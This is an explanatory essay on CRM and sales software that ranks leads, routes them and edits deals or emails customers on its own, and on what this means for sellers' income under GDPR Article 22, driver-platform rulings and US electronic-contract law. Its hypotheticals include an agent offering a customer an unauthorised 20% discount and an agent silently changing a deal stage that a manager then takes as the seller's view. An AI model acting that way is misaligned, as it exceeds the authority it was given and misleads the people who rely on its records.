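# Sales and CRM software that decides and acts for its users: automation, human review and a seller's income

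## What sales software does and where it now acts alone

Companies that employ salespeople usually track their customers, contacts and deals in a shared record called a customer relationship management system, or CRM. Salesforce, Microsoft and HubSpot all sell one. With a basic CRM, a seller makes a call and then types in the result. Vendors later added software that recommends whom to call first, and they now also offer software that writes to the customer and edits the record itself. *AI agents for sales*, a HubSpot guide updated on 6 October 2026, lists updating CRM records, researching accounts, drafting outreach and assigning leads to sellers among the tasks that such software does "autonomously".

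Sellers use these systems, and their pay depends on what they sell, whether they are employed or self-employed. An entry in the CRM can therefore change a seller's income, so it matters whether a person or the software made it.

### From lead to commission

A sale begins as a lead, an unvetted person or company that might buy. In an archived, undated account of its sales organisation, Microsoft says leads arrive when someone signs up for a product trial, attends a webinar or fills in a form to download a document. The company marketed to more than 10 million leads a year. Most leads never buy, so the next step is qualification, finding out whether a lead is worth a seller's time. One common checklist, BANT (budget, authority, need and timeline), covers whether the lead can pay, makes the buying decision, has a need the product meets and wants it soon. A lead that passes becomes an opportunity,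 the CRM's term for a possible deal.

Each opportunity has a field for its deal stage, with values such as "qualification", "proposal" or "closed won". Managers use the stages to forecast revenue. A common method gives every stage a probability of closing, multiplies each deal's amount by the probability of its stage, and adds up the results. A deal worth 10,000 adds 2,000 to the forecast at a stage with a 20% chance of closing, and 6,000 at a later stage with a 60% chance. Anyone who changes the field from the earlier stage to the later one raises the forecast by 4,000, even if the customer has done nothing new.

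A seller's pay depends on the same records. A commission is the part of her pay that comes from sales, either a share of the price or a fixed sum per deal. A quota is the amount she should sell in a month, quarter or year. Pay plans vary widely, but many pay a higher commission rate on sales above the quota. A seller who repeatedly misses her quota may lose her job.

Marta, an invented seller who serves as the example from here on, receives 100 leads a month and has time to work on 40. She earns a commission of 500 currency units on each sale. Her employer's software ranks her leads and decides which ones reach her at all. It also sends follow-up emails in her name and edits the stages of her deals, which her manager sees in the weekly forecast. Each month 60 leads get no call from her, and the ranking strongly affects which ones.

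### Rules, scores and agents

Software does this work with three different techniques. The oldest is the fixed rule, which a person writes in advance and which gives the same result whenever its conditions hold. Microsoft used rules to match each lead with one of its own sellers who covered the right region and knew the product. Other rules kept sellers from calling customers too often or outside the customers' working hours. A seller who knows the rules can predict where the next lead will go.

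A predictive score replaces the written condition with an estimate from past cases. Salesforce's Einstein Lead Scoring gives each lead a number from 1 to 99 according to how well it fits the earlier successes of the company using it. According to Salesforce's training material, the software searches all the company's stored data on past leads for patterns among those that converted, and updates the score as new data come in. Microsoft's model examined more than 200 data points, including whether the phone number was valid, whether the email address came from a workplace or a university, the contact's seniority, and how much the lead had used a trial product. No person set the weight of each item, so if Marta disagrees with a score of 31, she has no rule to point to.

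An agent is software that uses a language model to choose and carry out steps with tools such as email and the CRM. Hueffner's *AI Sales Agents*, a guide published by Salesforce, distinguishes agents from simple workflow automation by their ability to learn, to analyse data and to act on their own. The claim that they learn may be as much marketing as description, but their ability to act is easy to confirm from the products' manuals.

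Once a user or a rule has enrolled a contact, HubSpot's prospecting agent, for example, looks through up to a year of form submissions, page views, calls, meetings, notes and opened emails, and uses them to write messages. In its adaptive setting, it also changes the messages' timing and content according to how the contact behaves. HubSpot's manual, *Set up and use the prospecting agent*, gives a limit of 1,000 emails a day as of May 2026. The emails can come from the address of the contact's owner, the seller responsible for that contact, so emails to Marta's leads can come from her address.

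### From suggestion to unannounced action

Sales software can act alone or wait for a person's approval, whichever technique it uses. In 1978, Sheridan and Verplank drew up a ten-level scale of how much a person still decides when working with a machine, for remote-controlled work under the sea. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces today's scales for AI agents back to it. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) turned the scale into a general model in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. At level 1 the human does everything without help, and at level 10 the computer acts and ignores the human. Four steps from that range are enough to describe sales software.

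| Step | What the software does when it concludes that a deal has reached a new stage | Level of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion | Shows the new stage; the seller enters it herself or ignores it | 2 to 4 |
| Action after approval | Changes the field once she consents | 5 |
| Action with notice | Changes the field and tells her afterwards | 7 |
| Action without notice | Changes the field; she may find out only if she looks | 8 and above |

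Level 6, missing from the table, gives the human a limited time to veto before the computer goes ahead.

Vendors' labels do not match these steps exactly. Salesforce offers a "suggestive mode" for deal updates, in which a seller reviews, edits and approves each change. The software then fills in the field, so this is action after approval. HubSpot's email agent has two settings, "Review before sending" and "Send automatically". HubSpot tells customers that they can read the emails at any time under the second setting, but the agent sends them without waiting for review. That setting therefore belongs in or near the bottom row.

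Lead scoring is harder to classify because the same system can both suggest and act. In Microsoft's system, only leads that scored above a threshold moved on to the sellers, and a seller then asked for the "next best lead" and received one. The software suggested that lead to her, but it had already held back the leads below the threshold, and she had no occasion to notice. Microsoft reports that the share of leads that became customers rose from 18% to 56% with this system. It doesn't give the number of sales, however, and a conversion rate can rise simply because sellers see fewer and better leads, even if sales stay the same.

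Parasuraman and colleagues also divided the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying the decision out. One system can automate each function to a different degree. When an agent reads Marta's emails, infers that a customer is ready for a quote and suggests moving the deal to the "proposal" stage, it has done the first three. If it then asks for her approval, she controls only the last. She can refuse the change, but the software has already chosen the emails behind its suggestion.

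More recent scales start from the user's role. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), by Feng and colleagues, has five levels, in which the user is an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer in turn. The agent contacts an approver only when it fails, reaches a high-risk state or needs consent for something consequential. *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025) tested a setting of this kind, in which the agent sent messages by itself but needed the participant's approval for any in which it detected potentially sensitive information. HubSpot's approval setting has no such middle option. Feng and colleagues list how to prevent "meaningless approvals" as an open problem for the approver level.

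An essay from the National Academies on human control of AI systems objects that all such scales treat control as a fixed quantity, so that whatever the machine gains the user must lose. A driver who can switch automatic parking on or off has more automation and no less control. This seems right, and it makes it important who can switch the automation on or off. In sales software that person is often someone other than the seller. Microsoft allows an organisation to deploy its Sales Qualification Agent in only one mode, either research alone or research together with emails to leads. The organisation can move from the first to the second, but Microsoft does not support moving back. HubSpot gives the individual seller more say, since its agent cannot send from her inbox until she ticks a box to allow it. But whoever has permission to set up the agent chooses whether emails are reviewed or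 sent automatically.

### Salesforce's agent at work

Salesforce's *Agentforce for Sales Pipeline Management Implementation Guide* (2025) describes step by step how an agent manages a seller's pipeline, the stock of open deals. An administrator chooses which deals the agent will cover and whether it runs once, daily or weekly. On each run, the software adds the agent to the team for each eligible deal. It then gathers the deal's call transcripts, emails and seller's notes and puts them in a prompt, the written instructions given to a language model. The software uses one prompt to get a deal stage from the model and another to get a next step.

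By default, the answers are proposals. The seller opens her list of deals, sees that one has something to review, and accepts or edits it. An administrator can let the software make the changes itself by turning on a setting named "Update Fields Autonomously". In Salesforce's training exercise *Test Your Agent*, the learner turns on this setting and pastes in a note about a meeting with a fictional manufacturer that wants a demonstration. After the next run, a column beside the deal shows "Stage Updated" or "Next Step Updated", which the learner can click for details. The software has changed the deal without approval and notified the seller, but only in two or three words. The implementation guide also lists the status "Updated", which means that a user, "either human or agent", has accepted the suggestion, so Marta's manager could not tell from that status alone whether she had agreed to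 the new stage.

Gong, Shu and Joshi describe running the agent for a large sales force in *How an AI CRM System Generated 1M+ Recommendations While Maintaining Data Integrity*, an interview on Salesforce's engineering blog. The agent has to process hundreds of thousands of opportunities in nine hours overnight so that sellers have the results in the morning. A single deal can require up to 27,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The platform accepted 300 requests a minute, or 162,000 in nine hours, which is less than one per deal. The engineers queued the work and separated scheduling from execution. They also limited the agent to recent email threads and had it use a voice call transcript when a video transcript wasn't quickly available. This cut retrieval time from 1.35 seconds to about 0.6, but it also means the agent may propose a deal's stage without considering older emails.

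The agent produced 1.04 million recommendations a month for 13,000 sellers, an average of 80 each, or roughly four per working day. Sellers saw fewer, since Gong and colleagues write of "hundreds of thousands" of actions that reached users. One possible reason is that the agent has wider access to data than the sellers do, and a later check withholds the details of any recommendation based on records a particular seller may not open. Each recommendation comes with a reason and with citations to lines in a transcript or email. Gong and colleagues say this matters because a wrong stage spreads to dashboards and other downstream systems, and the recommendations directly affect forecasts.

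All of these figures come from the vendor, as does the claim that the agent contributes to a 75% reduction in the time that manual updates take. The interview gives no method for the 75% figure and does not name the employer of the 13,000 sellers. It also gives no error rate, and without one, readers can tell little from the volume about whether the records got better.

The agent can already work with human review or by itself. Gong and colleagues expect customers to begin with review, check that the recommendations are sound, and then let the agent make changes by itself, one field at a time according to how sensitive the field is. They leave each customer to decide when to do this, and set no date or minimum level of accuracy.

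But Salesforce promises sellers "final approval over every agent action" in *Agentforce Sales*, the announcement of its range of sales agents.

CX Foundation (2026), a trade outlet that covered the launch in March, reported that the agent may update fields automatically "with a prompt from the seller". Both descriptions fit the suggestive mode. When the autonomous switch is on, the agent can update fields without the seller's approval or prompt, and she learns of the change afterwards.

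### Deciding about the seller, acting for the seller

The software makes some decisions about Marta and also acts for her. When her employer uses it to rank her leads or send a promising one to a colleague, she lives with the result, so it matters whether she can see and contest the decision. When it writes to a customer from her address, the customer will take the words as hers. That raises the questions of whether she agreed to the message and who is responsible for a mistake in it.

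Some functions belong to both. An agent that updates deal stages helps Marta by saving her a chore. But her manager judges her by the forecast, so if the agent wrongly moves a deal back a stage, her quarter looks worse.

Microsoft's Sales Qualification Agent is a less obvious case. In August 2025 Microsoft announced in *Dynamics 365 Sales* (2025), a notice to customers, that the agent was "now fully autonomous". It takes on lower-priority leads that sellers have no time for, emails hundreds of them at once, rejects those that do not meet the criteria and hands the interested ones to a seller. Microsoft says the agent does this "rather than act on behalf of sellers", which would mean that it acts for the employer alone.

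If such an agent took over the 60 leads that Marta cannot reach, she might well gain from it. Salesforce reports that agents contacted 130,000 of its own untouched leads in four months and created 3,200 opportunities, about 2.5%. Marta would receive a few warm leads that she would otherwise never have had. She would also lose any lead that the agent wrongly disqualified, and she would probably not hear of it, because the lead would never appear in her list. The employer's criteria, or a score, put those 60 leads in the low-priority pile.

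## When ranking and assigning leads is a decision about a seller's income

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has a legal effect on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Marta's employer uses software that puts 60 of her 100 leads in a low-priority pile. For Article 22 to help her, the ranking has to count as a decision, and its effect on her has to be large enough. It also matters whether a person took a meaningful part, but suppose for now that nobody at her company checks the ranking.

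### When a score counts as a decision

The leading case began when a lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German company that rates people's creditworthiness. SCHUFA gives lenders a score that estimates how likely a person is to repay, on the assumption that they will behave as others with similar characteristics did. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase some of the data as incorrect. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the lenders made the decisions.

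The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected that argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. The court read the word "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a probability. It held that a score is itself a decision with a significant effect when it plays "a determining role" in whether a bank grants credit. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. A score that plays this role is unlawful unless one of the exceptions in Article 22 applies.

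The judges were worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not get an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA would not have to give one because it had made no decision, and the bank would be unable to because banks generally don't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores. Companies could then avoid the rule by splitting a decision into two steps and calling the first one preparation.

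Something similar can happen inside a sales organisation. A vendor supplies the scoring model, someone in the employer's sales operations team sets a threshold, and Marta's manager sees only the resulting list. If she asks why she never received a certain lead, he can point to the score but probably can't explain it. But her employer has a weaker excuse than SCHUFA had. It normally runs the vendor's software on its own records and acts on the result itself, so it can hardly claim that someone else made the decision.

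A 2023 commentary on Verfassungsblog, a legal forum, described it as less clear that a credit score can be a decision, and noted that the CJEU relied on the referring court's description of how lenders behave. This limits the judgment to scores that determine the outcome in practice. It also makes a score's legal status depend on how often sellers follow it, which an employer can count, though the judges named no percentage at which a score becomes a decision. If sellers call one in a hundred of the leads that the software scores low, the score more or less determines who gets a call, but if they call thirty in a hundred, it is closer to advice.

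The United Kingdom's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), reads "decision" more broadly still in its draft guidance. Wiggin's *Automated decision making ICO consults on guidance*, a law firm's summary, quotes its proposed definition as "a conclusion or outcome reached after consideration or analysis" that may influence actions or engage a person's right. On this wording, a score counts as a decision if it could influence what somebody does, even if it doesn't settle the outcome. Almost every output of sales software meets that test, so the other conditions have to separate the serious cases from the trivial ones.

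Ranking people by priority can count as automated decision-making (ADM). The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) gives the example of a hospital whose software sorts incoming patients by urgency. The hospital turns nobody away, but if it triages patients by predicted risk without meaningful human involvement, the ICO counts this as ADM. Recruitment is a closer comparison for a sales team. In its commentary *AI and recruitment the ICO is watching*, the law firm Edwin Coe warns employers that if they use software to rank or shortlist applicants, there is a good chance they are making automated decisions without knowing it.

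### Visible lists, hidden leads and automatic routing

If Marta sees all 100 leads sorted by score and can call any of them, the SCHUFA reasoning fits badly. In SCHUFA, the bank relied on the score and OQ bore the result, whereas Marta does both, and nobody else uses the ranking to do anything to her. The list may still be a decision under the ICO's definition, since it influences whom she calls, but her own choice comes between the list and her pay. That changes if her manager checks whether she works down the list in order, because the ranking is then an instruction, however it is labelled on screen.

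Now suppose the software hides every lead below a certain score, as Microsoft's system did. Marta can't call those leads because she doesn't know about them. This is a decision on either reading, because a low score has the same result every time, which is more than the CJEU required for SCHUFA's scores.

Marta chooses which of the 40 leads she can see to call. Her employer might cite this as human involvement, but the other 60 leads were gone before she chose anything. The ICO warns of this kind of mistake, saying that organisations that misidentify the decision or its significant effect can also misjudge whether a person was involved at the right point.

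Automatic routing is the clearest case of software making a decision. The software gives a lead either to Marta or to her colleague Jonas, and whoever doesn't get it has no say.

A serious objection to applying any of this to the hidden list is that a lead score, unlike OQ's score, is not about the seller it affects. It estimates whether a customer will buy and contains nothing about Marta, although she loses money if it is wrong. Recital 71 of the GDPR, one of the introductory passages that explain the law's purpose, refers to a decision "evaluating personal aspects relating to him or her", meaning the person who has the right. Article 22 itself requires automated processing and an effect on the person but doesn't contain those words, so a court could interpret it without the narrower description. The SCHUFA judgment doesn't resolve the matter, because the person scored in that case was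 also the person affected.

The objection seems strong against a pure lead score, but it fails once the software uses data about the seller, as routing software often does. "Performance at work" comes first in the recital's list of things that profiling may analyse or predict, and a rule that sends the best leads to the sellers with the best results evaluates that performance. Marta may therefore have better legal protection against routing by her sales record than against a filter that costs her just as much.

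The lead may also have a claim. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), a Berlin court in August 2026 upheld a regulator's order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks on prospective customers before it would visit a site. Most leads lose very little when a salesperson doesn't call them, so the effect of lead scoring will usually be too small to support a claim by the customer.

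### What a ranking is worth to the seller

Marta's 100 leads would produce 5 sales on average if she could call all of them, but she has time for only 40. Suppose the best 40 convert at 10% and the other 60 at about 1.7%. With a perfect ranking, she calls the best 40 and makes 4 sales on average. If she picks 40 at random, each has a 5% chance and she makes 2. At 500 in commission per sale, the difference is 1,000 a month, or half of what she earns with the perfect ranking.

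After a bad month, Marta would have trouble telling from her own results whether the software had ranked her leads poorly or she had been unlucky. If the calls succeed or fail independently of each other, a month of calls in random order has about a one-in-four chance of bringing in at least as many sales as a month of calls in the perfect order.

Hiding the low scores may cost her less than one would expect. She couldn't have called those 60 leads as well as her top 40, so she loses income only if she knows something about them that the software doesn't. Suppose the 60 would yield one sale on average, all of it from five former customers whose names she would recognise, each with a 20% chance of buying. If she could see them, she would call them instead of five of her top 40, which together are worth half a sale. Hiding them then costs her half a sale, or 250 a month.

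These figures are invented and assume a perfect score. Liu (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Customer Acquisition in Retail Financial Services*, reports a randomised experiment with a real score, involving about 11,000 people who sold insurance through the mobile app of one of China's largest independent insurance agencies. All of them could see how consumers had responded to advertising content on WeChat, the country's largest social network. Between 9 August and 16 November 2021, the app randomly assigned each seller to one of two groups when she first opened the relevant page. One group saw the old page, and the other also saw an estimate of each consumer's intention to buy, shown as a score and as a label of high, middle or low. The software calculated this estimate from the same responses that all the sellers could already see, so the experiment tested the value of having the data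 processed.

The sellers with the score brought in 14% more in insurance premiums. Their commission income rose by 16%, and their average commission per policy by 22%. Click records from the app show that they gave more attention to the top-ranked consumers. They became better at converting people with high and middle scores and less successful with those with low scores. Most of the gain came from new clients, and long-term policies, which are harder to sell, made up a larger share of sales.

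The gain was larger among sellers without a college degree, those with less than the median experience, and those outside the top quarter in earlier sales. This makes sense if the best sellers could already read the raw data about as well as the software did. Losing the ranking may therefore hurt a beginner in Marta's position more than a veteran.

Liu's result is far better evidence than Microsoft's rise in conversion rates, because chance alone decided who got the score and the outcome was money. It also suggests a smaller gain than the worked example, since Marta doesn't really call people in random order. If her own judgement already brings her 3 sales a month, a 16% gain on 1,500 in commission is a welcome 240, but far less than the example's 1,000.

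Insurance sellers are expected to find out how risky a customer is as well as whether he will buy. Liu found that sellers with the score collected less information about risk and brought in riskier customers, a harm to the insurer that their commission didn't reflect. Economists call this adverse selection. The people most likely to make a claim are also keen to buy, so an insurer that can't tell them apart from other customers ends up with too many of them. The sellers didn't match these customers to more expensive products either. An employer that sees its sellers earning more while it takes on worse risks might well change the ranking or the pay plan, which could shrink the sellers' gain.

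The 2021 experiment tested a ranking that sellers could see and ignore, before companies had software agents that write to customers. The app didn't withhold consumers from any seller. As far as the design shows, the score didn't move leads between sellers either, since it ranked people who had responded to a seller's own posts. Routing leads from a shared pool is different because one seller's gain can be a colleague's loss.

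### How routing turns luck into pay

Marta and Jonas are equally good at selling. Last month each received 100 leads from the same pool. Jonas made 6 sales and Marta made 4. That difference is unremarkable, because two equally able people who make 10 sales between them split them evenly only about one time in four.

If we ignore the limit on their time, Marta and Jonas can each call every lead the software sends them. The employer wants whoever sells more to get more leads, so it assigns new leads in proportion to cumulative sales. Jonas has made 6 of the 10 sales so far, so this month he gets 60% of the leads, which is 120, and Marta gets 80. Both convert 5% of their leads, so on average he makes 6 sales and she makes 4. He earns 3,000 in commission and she earns 2,000. With an even split, each would have earned 2,500.

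The new sales confirm the old ratio, and they go on doing so. Consider the next single sale. With a probability of 6 in 10 it is Jonas's, and his share of all sales becomes 7 out of 11. With a probability of 4 in 10 it is Marta's, and his share falls to 6 out of 11. His expected share is

0.6 × 7/11 + 0.4 × 6/11 = 6.6/11 = 0.6,

exactly where it started. The same calculation works for any pair of numbers, so the expected split stays at 60 to 40 however long the rule runs. Mathematicians know this process as Pólya's urn, after a model in which one draws a ball from an urn and puts it back with another of the same colour.

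The expected split of 60 to 40 is an average, and the final split varies. Early sales can change the shares a lot and later ones hardly at all, so the split gradually settles at a level that depends on luck in the first months. Marta overtakes Jonas for good in about a quarter of cases, and Jonas finishes with more than three quarters of the leads in about a sixth. The rule doesn't tend to bring two equal sellers back to equal shares.

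A blunter rule sends every lead to whoever has the most sales. Jonas then gets all 200 leads a month and Marta gets none, so her count stays at 4. If she were the better seller and converted at 8%, she would make 16 sales from those leads, compared with Jonas's 10. The employer would lose 6 sales a month and couldn't tell from its records, because they would contain no new evidence about her.

Part of the trouble is that a sales count depends on how many leads a seller receives as well as on skill. Suppose the employer instead assigns leads in proportion to the conversion rate, which is sales divided by leads received. Jonas starts at 6% and Marta at 4%, so the split in the second month is again 60 to 40. After an average month, in which each sells to 5% of their new leads, he has 12 sales from 220 leads in total and she has 8 from 180. Their rates are now 5.5% and 4.4%, so the next split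 is about 55 to 45, and it approaches an even one as the records grow. The split doesn't even out if the employer gives every lead to the seller with the highest rate. Jonas's rate falls towards 5%, but Marta's stays at 4% because she gets no new leads, so he continues to receive them all.

An employer can fairly answer that sellers differ, and that customers and the company both gain when good sellers get good leads. That is a reason to collect enough evidence of who the good sellers are before assigning leads on that basis. If two equally good sellers receive equally good leads and make 100 sales between them, chance alone produces a split of 60 to 40 or wider about 6% of the time. If they make only 10 sales, a split of 6 to 4 or wider happens about 75% of the time.

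Tests of sales software don't usually measure how assigning leads affects sellers' incomes. CRMArena-Pro, a benchmark of how well agents carry out CRM work, includes lead routing among its 19 tasks. *CRMWeaver* (Lai, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists 200 routing cases, half for sales to businesses and half for sales to consumers. It describes their category as a test of whether an agent can follow predefined processes and act on specific rules, and it counts an answer as correct only if it matches the expected one exactly. The benchmark therefore takes the employer's routing policy as given. An agent that faithfully applied a rule giving every lead to one seller would get full marks, and the benchmark isn't designed to test whether two equally good sellers would earn the same under the policy.

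### When lost income is a significant effect

Article 22 covers decisions that have a "legal effect", such as ending a contract, or that affect a person "similarly significantly". The GDPR sets no monetary threshold for the second kind. Recital 71 gives the examples of automatically refusing an online credit application and recruiting without human intervention, so the legislators had in mind lost opportunities as well as the loss of existing rights. Under the ICO's draft, as Wiggin quotes it, the decision must have "an equivalent impact on someone's circumstances, behaviour, opportunities, or choices", and context is critical. The same decision can matter more to one person than to another, and the ICO notes that people in financially precarious situations may be less able to understand or challenge decisions and more exposed to harm from inaccurate ones.

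The cases closest to Marta's involve drivers. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on claims by drivers against Uber and a competitor, Ola. The drivers wanted the companies to explain how their software treated them, and relied on the right to an explanation of automated decisions under Article 22. In 2021 a lower court had found that Uber's automatic matching of drivers with passengers did not significantly affect the drivers. The appeal judges instead treated it as a decision with a significant effect on the drivers, whose income depends on it, and ordered Uber to explain how it worked. They also ordered Ola to explain how it used earnings profiles and fraud probability scores.

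The most useful part of the litigation for sales software is that the appeal judges accepted that allocating rides was significant, even though a single ride is worth little and a driver who misses one can wait for the next. One of Marta's leads is worth 25 on average, a 5% chance of earning 500. If a court looked at her leads one at a time, it would never find a routing decision significant. To find one significant, it would have to look at the rule that distributes leads month after month, and the Amsterdam ruling gives her an argument that it should.

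The largest penalty so far for automated decisions about drivers came in August 2026, when the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber 824,990,000 euros over deactivation, the blocking of drivers' accounts. The CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator that cooperated in the case, sets out the findings. Uber's software blocked accounts temporarily when it suspected fraud, and temporarily or permanently when customers' ratings were low. The Dutch authority found no human intervention in these decisions. It considered their effect significant because a driver with a blocked account can't take rides or earn money from them. Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, said of the drivers that "from one moment to the next they no longer had any income".

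Temporary blocks counted as well as permanent ones, and so did the loss of income from a single source. Security Affairs' *When the Algorithm Fires You* reproduces the authority's statement, which refers to the income that drivers lost "via Uber" while their accounts were inactive. The statement does not distinguish between drivers who could have driven for someone else and those who could not.

Uber contests much of this. Sterling, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, reported for Reuters that the decision was dated 17 August and concerned incidents from 2018 to 2022. Uber told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it had never automated the decision to deactivate a driver permanently. It also called the fine disproportionate, because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021.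 PPC Land reported that Uber has since appealed, so a court may yet reduce the fine or set it aside. The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions. PPC Land points out that the published summary doesn't divide the fine between the two infringements, so the size of the fine is a poor guide to how seriously the authority takes automation alone.

### How far the comparison with drivers goes

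A seller who gets worse leads usually loses part of her income gradually, while a driver whose account is blocked loses all her income from the platform at once. How much the seller loses depends on the routing rule and on how her employer pays her. Marta and Jonas can again serve as an example. They share 200 leads a month and have time to call them all. An even split would bring Marta 2,500 in commission. In one version of her contract she earns only commission, and in the other she also gets a fixed salary of 2,000.

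| What happens to Marta's leads | Commission only | Salary of 2,000 plus commission |
|---|---|---|
| Even split | 2,500 | 4,500 |
| 40% of the leads, in proportion to past sales | 2,000 (20% less) | 4,000 (11% less) |
| No leads, because Jonas has the higher count | 0 (100% less) | 2,000 (56% less) |

A commission-only seller who receives no leads is in the same position as the blocked driver, even though nobody has closed her account. Many self-employed sellers work on commission only, and the comparison fits them well. Marta, who has a salary and a 40% share of the leads, loses 11% of her pay, and a court could reasonably decide either way. It might call the loss modest if it looked at one month, but over a year the loss comes to 6,000, and the rule does nothing to end it.

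An employed seller has other protections that a driver on a platform may lack. Her manager can give her leads by hand, lower her quota or take the software's effect into account when he judges her results. She may also have customers of her own who don't come through the routing system. An employer could argue that the software therefore decides only a small part of her income, but would need evidence that managers do step in. If Marta's manager compares her with Jonas on sales alone, and doesn't know that Jonas received 50% more leads, his judgement makes the effect worse. She may miss her quota and then lose her job because of a difference that started with one lucky month.

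The comparison with the drivers' cases is also weaker when the software uses information about customers rather than sellers. Uber's systems clearly evaluated drivers, because they used each driver's conduct and customers' opinions of her, whereas a lead score evaluates a customer. Routing leads by sellers' past sales is similar to the drivers' cases in this respect, and most similar to Ola's earnings profiles. Hiding low-scoring leads is much less similar, even when it reduces a seller's pay by the same amount.

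A seller also has no claim to any particular lead. Sales managers divided leads unequally long before they had software for it, and some had worse reasons than a conversion rate. If Article 22 applies, Marta's employer must either keep a person meaningfully involved in the decision or satisfy one of the exceptions. The article doesn't entitle her to half the pool, so she may still get 80 leads to Jonas's 120.

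## Acting in a seller's name

If Marta's email agent sends messages without waiting for review, a customer can receive an offer from her address before she has read it. This is delegated action, in which software sends, books, promises or records something and other people take it as the seller's own act. Sorting Marta's inbox isn't delegated action, even when an agent does it without her, because nobody takes the sorting as something she said.

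If the software only drafts an email, and Marta reads it, changes a sentence and sends it, she has used a writing aid, and the email is as much hers as one she built from a template. But an approval button doesn't guarantee that she reads each draft. If she approves 80 emails in a minute, her customers receive emails that nobody has read, and the software is effectively acting on her behalf.

LinkedIn, the professional network where many sellers look for customers, judges AI-assisted writing by whose views it expresses. Laura Lorenzetti, its global editorial vice-president, accepts AI help with writing but wants posts and comments to "represent your voice and your perspectives". LinkedIn is an unlikely source for this rule because, as Social Media Today's *LinkedIn wants to limit the reach of AI-generated content* points out, it has added AI tools to every part of its service, including a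 button to rewrite a post. The test still works fairly well for sales emails. An email that Marta hasn't read may express her view, but neither she nor the customer can be sure that it does.

The software can also write openly as the company's assistant. A customer who gets a wrong price from the assistant will blame the company, while the same price above Marta's signature makes her look careless or dishonest. Some messages fall in between, such as one from "Marta's AI assistant" sent from her own address with her photograph. Many customers would still expect her to take responsibility for it, so it is safer to treat it as delegated action.

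### Using an account and making a promise

When Marta ticks the box that lets HubSpot's agent send from her inbox, she gives the software permission to use her account. Authority to make a particular commitment comes separately from her employer, which has to supply the goods at the promised price. Marta may email any lead, but she may not give a discount of more than 10% without asking, so she can't authorize the software to do so either.

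Indicator's *ID-Verified Hot Chicks* describes companies that rent verified LinkedIn profiles from their owners and send thousands of direct messages from those profiles. One of them, Inmailers, offers to find the profiles, write the messages, manage the inboxes and book the sales calls. The owners can hardly complain, because they agreed to the use of their accounts. But recipients who trust the verified name believe that the profile's owner is writing to them, and the owner may know nothing about the product.

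Suppose a customer asks Marta about a deal worth 10,000. Her agent finds an old email in which a colleague gave someone 20% off, and offers the same. The customer accepts. Lawyers distinguish actual authority, which is what an employer has really allowed, from apparent authority, which is what its conduct leads an outsider reasonably to believe it has allowed. If Marta had made this offer herself, she would have lacked actual authority. She might well have had apparent authority, because her employer gave her the job of quoting prices and the customer can't see her limit. It would be harder for the customer to reasonably believe that she was allowed to offer 90% off. If the employer has to honour the 20% discount, it receives 8,000 instead of the 9,000 that Marta could have agreed to by herself.

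A meeting booked by an agent commits nobody to buy anything, but it could still expose the seller to a legal claim. Suppose Marta came from a competitor and personally promised, when she left, not to approach its customers for a year. Her agent finds one of them among the new leads, emails him and books a meeting. Her present employer allows the agent to book meetings with any lead, and the software has never processed the document containing her promise. Whether she has broken it may depend on its wording and on whether a court treats the agent's email as her approach to the customer. Defending herself could take time and money even if the claim failed.

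A change to a deal stage can harm a seller even if nobody outside the company ever sees it. On the evening before Marta's pay review, the agent processes a hesitant email from a customer and moves his deal back a stage, which lowers her forecast. Her manager assumes that she made the change and asks why she has lost confidence in the deal. The agent had permission to edit the field because an administrator had switched on automatic updates, but Marta had not authorised anyone to report this judgement as hers. Even if the new stage is correct, it harms her because her manager takes it for her opinion. A visible label with the agent's name would remove much of that harm.

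### Contracts that nobody has read

American law had rules for automated contracts long before companies sold agents built on language models. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law, defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that starts an action, or responds to one, without a person's review. Every state except New York has adopted the act, according to *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, an analysis by the law firm Proskauer.

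*Section 14* of the Act, as enacted by the Massachusetts General Court, allows two electronic agents to form a contract with each other "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". It also allows an electronic agent to form a contract with a person, as when Marta's customer accepts the discount. The drafters explained in their official comments that a lack of human intention at that moment is no defence, because the intention comes from the programming and use of the machine. Marta's employer therefore can't escape the discount merely by showing that she never read the email. It can still rely on the rest of contract law, which UETA does not change, and argue, for instance, that the email was not a firm offer.

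Under section 9, an electronic record belongs to a person if it was that person's act. The drafters gave three examples of orders that belong to a buyer: she types her name on the order, her authorized employee types it for her, or her computer issues the order under her name because she programmed it to buy stock when supplies run low. They wanted to prevent anyone from ascribing the act to the machine. They regarded the program as a tool with "no independent volition of its own", and held that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results.

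For the discount, this seems to leave the employer in a worse position than if Marta had written the email herself. In that case, the employer could have argued that she had exceeded her authority. A tool has no authority to exceed, so the offer looks like the employer's own act. An internal limit that the employer failed to build into the software is a weak excuse. Marta's name at the bottom doesn't normally make her a party to the contract, any more than her signature under an ordinary quote would. But a self-employed seller who uses an agent to sell her own services is bound by the contract herself, because she is the business.

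Similarly, under the federal E-SIGN Act, an electronic agent's involvement in forming a contract does not invalidate it, so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Other law determines who that person is.

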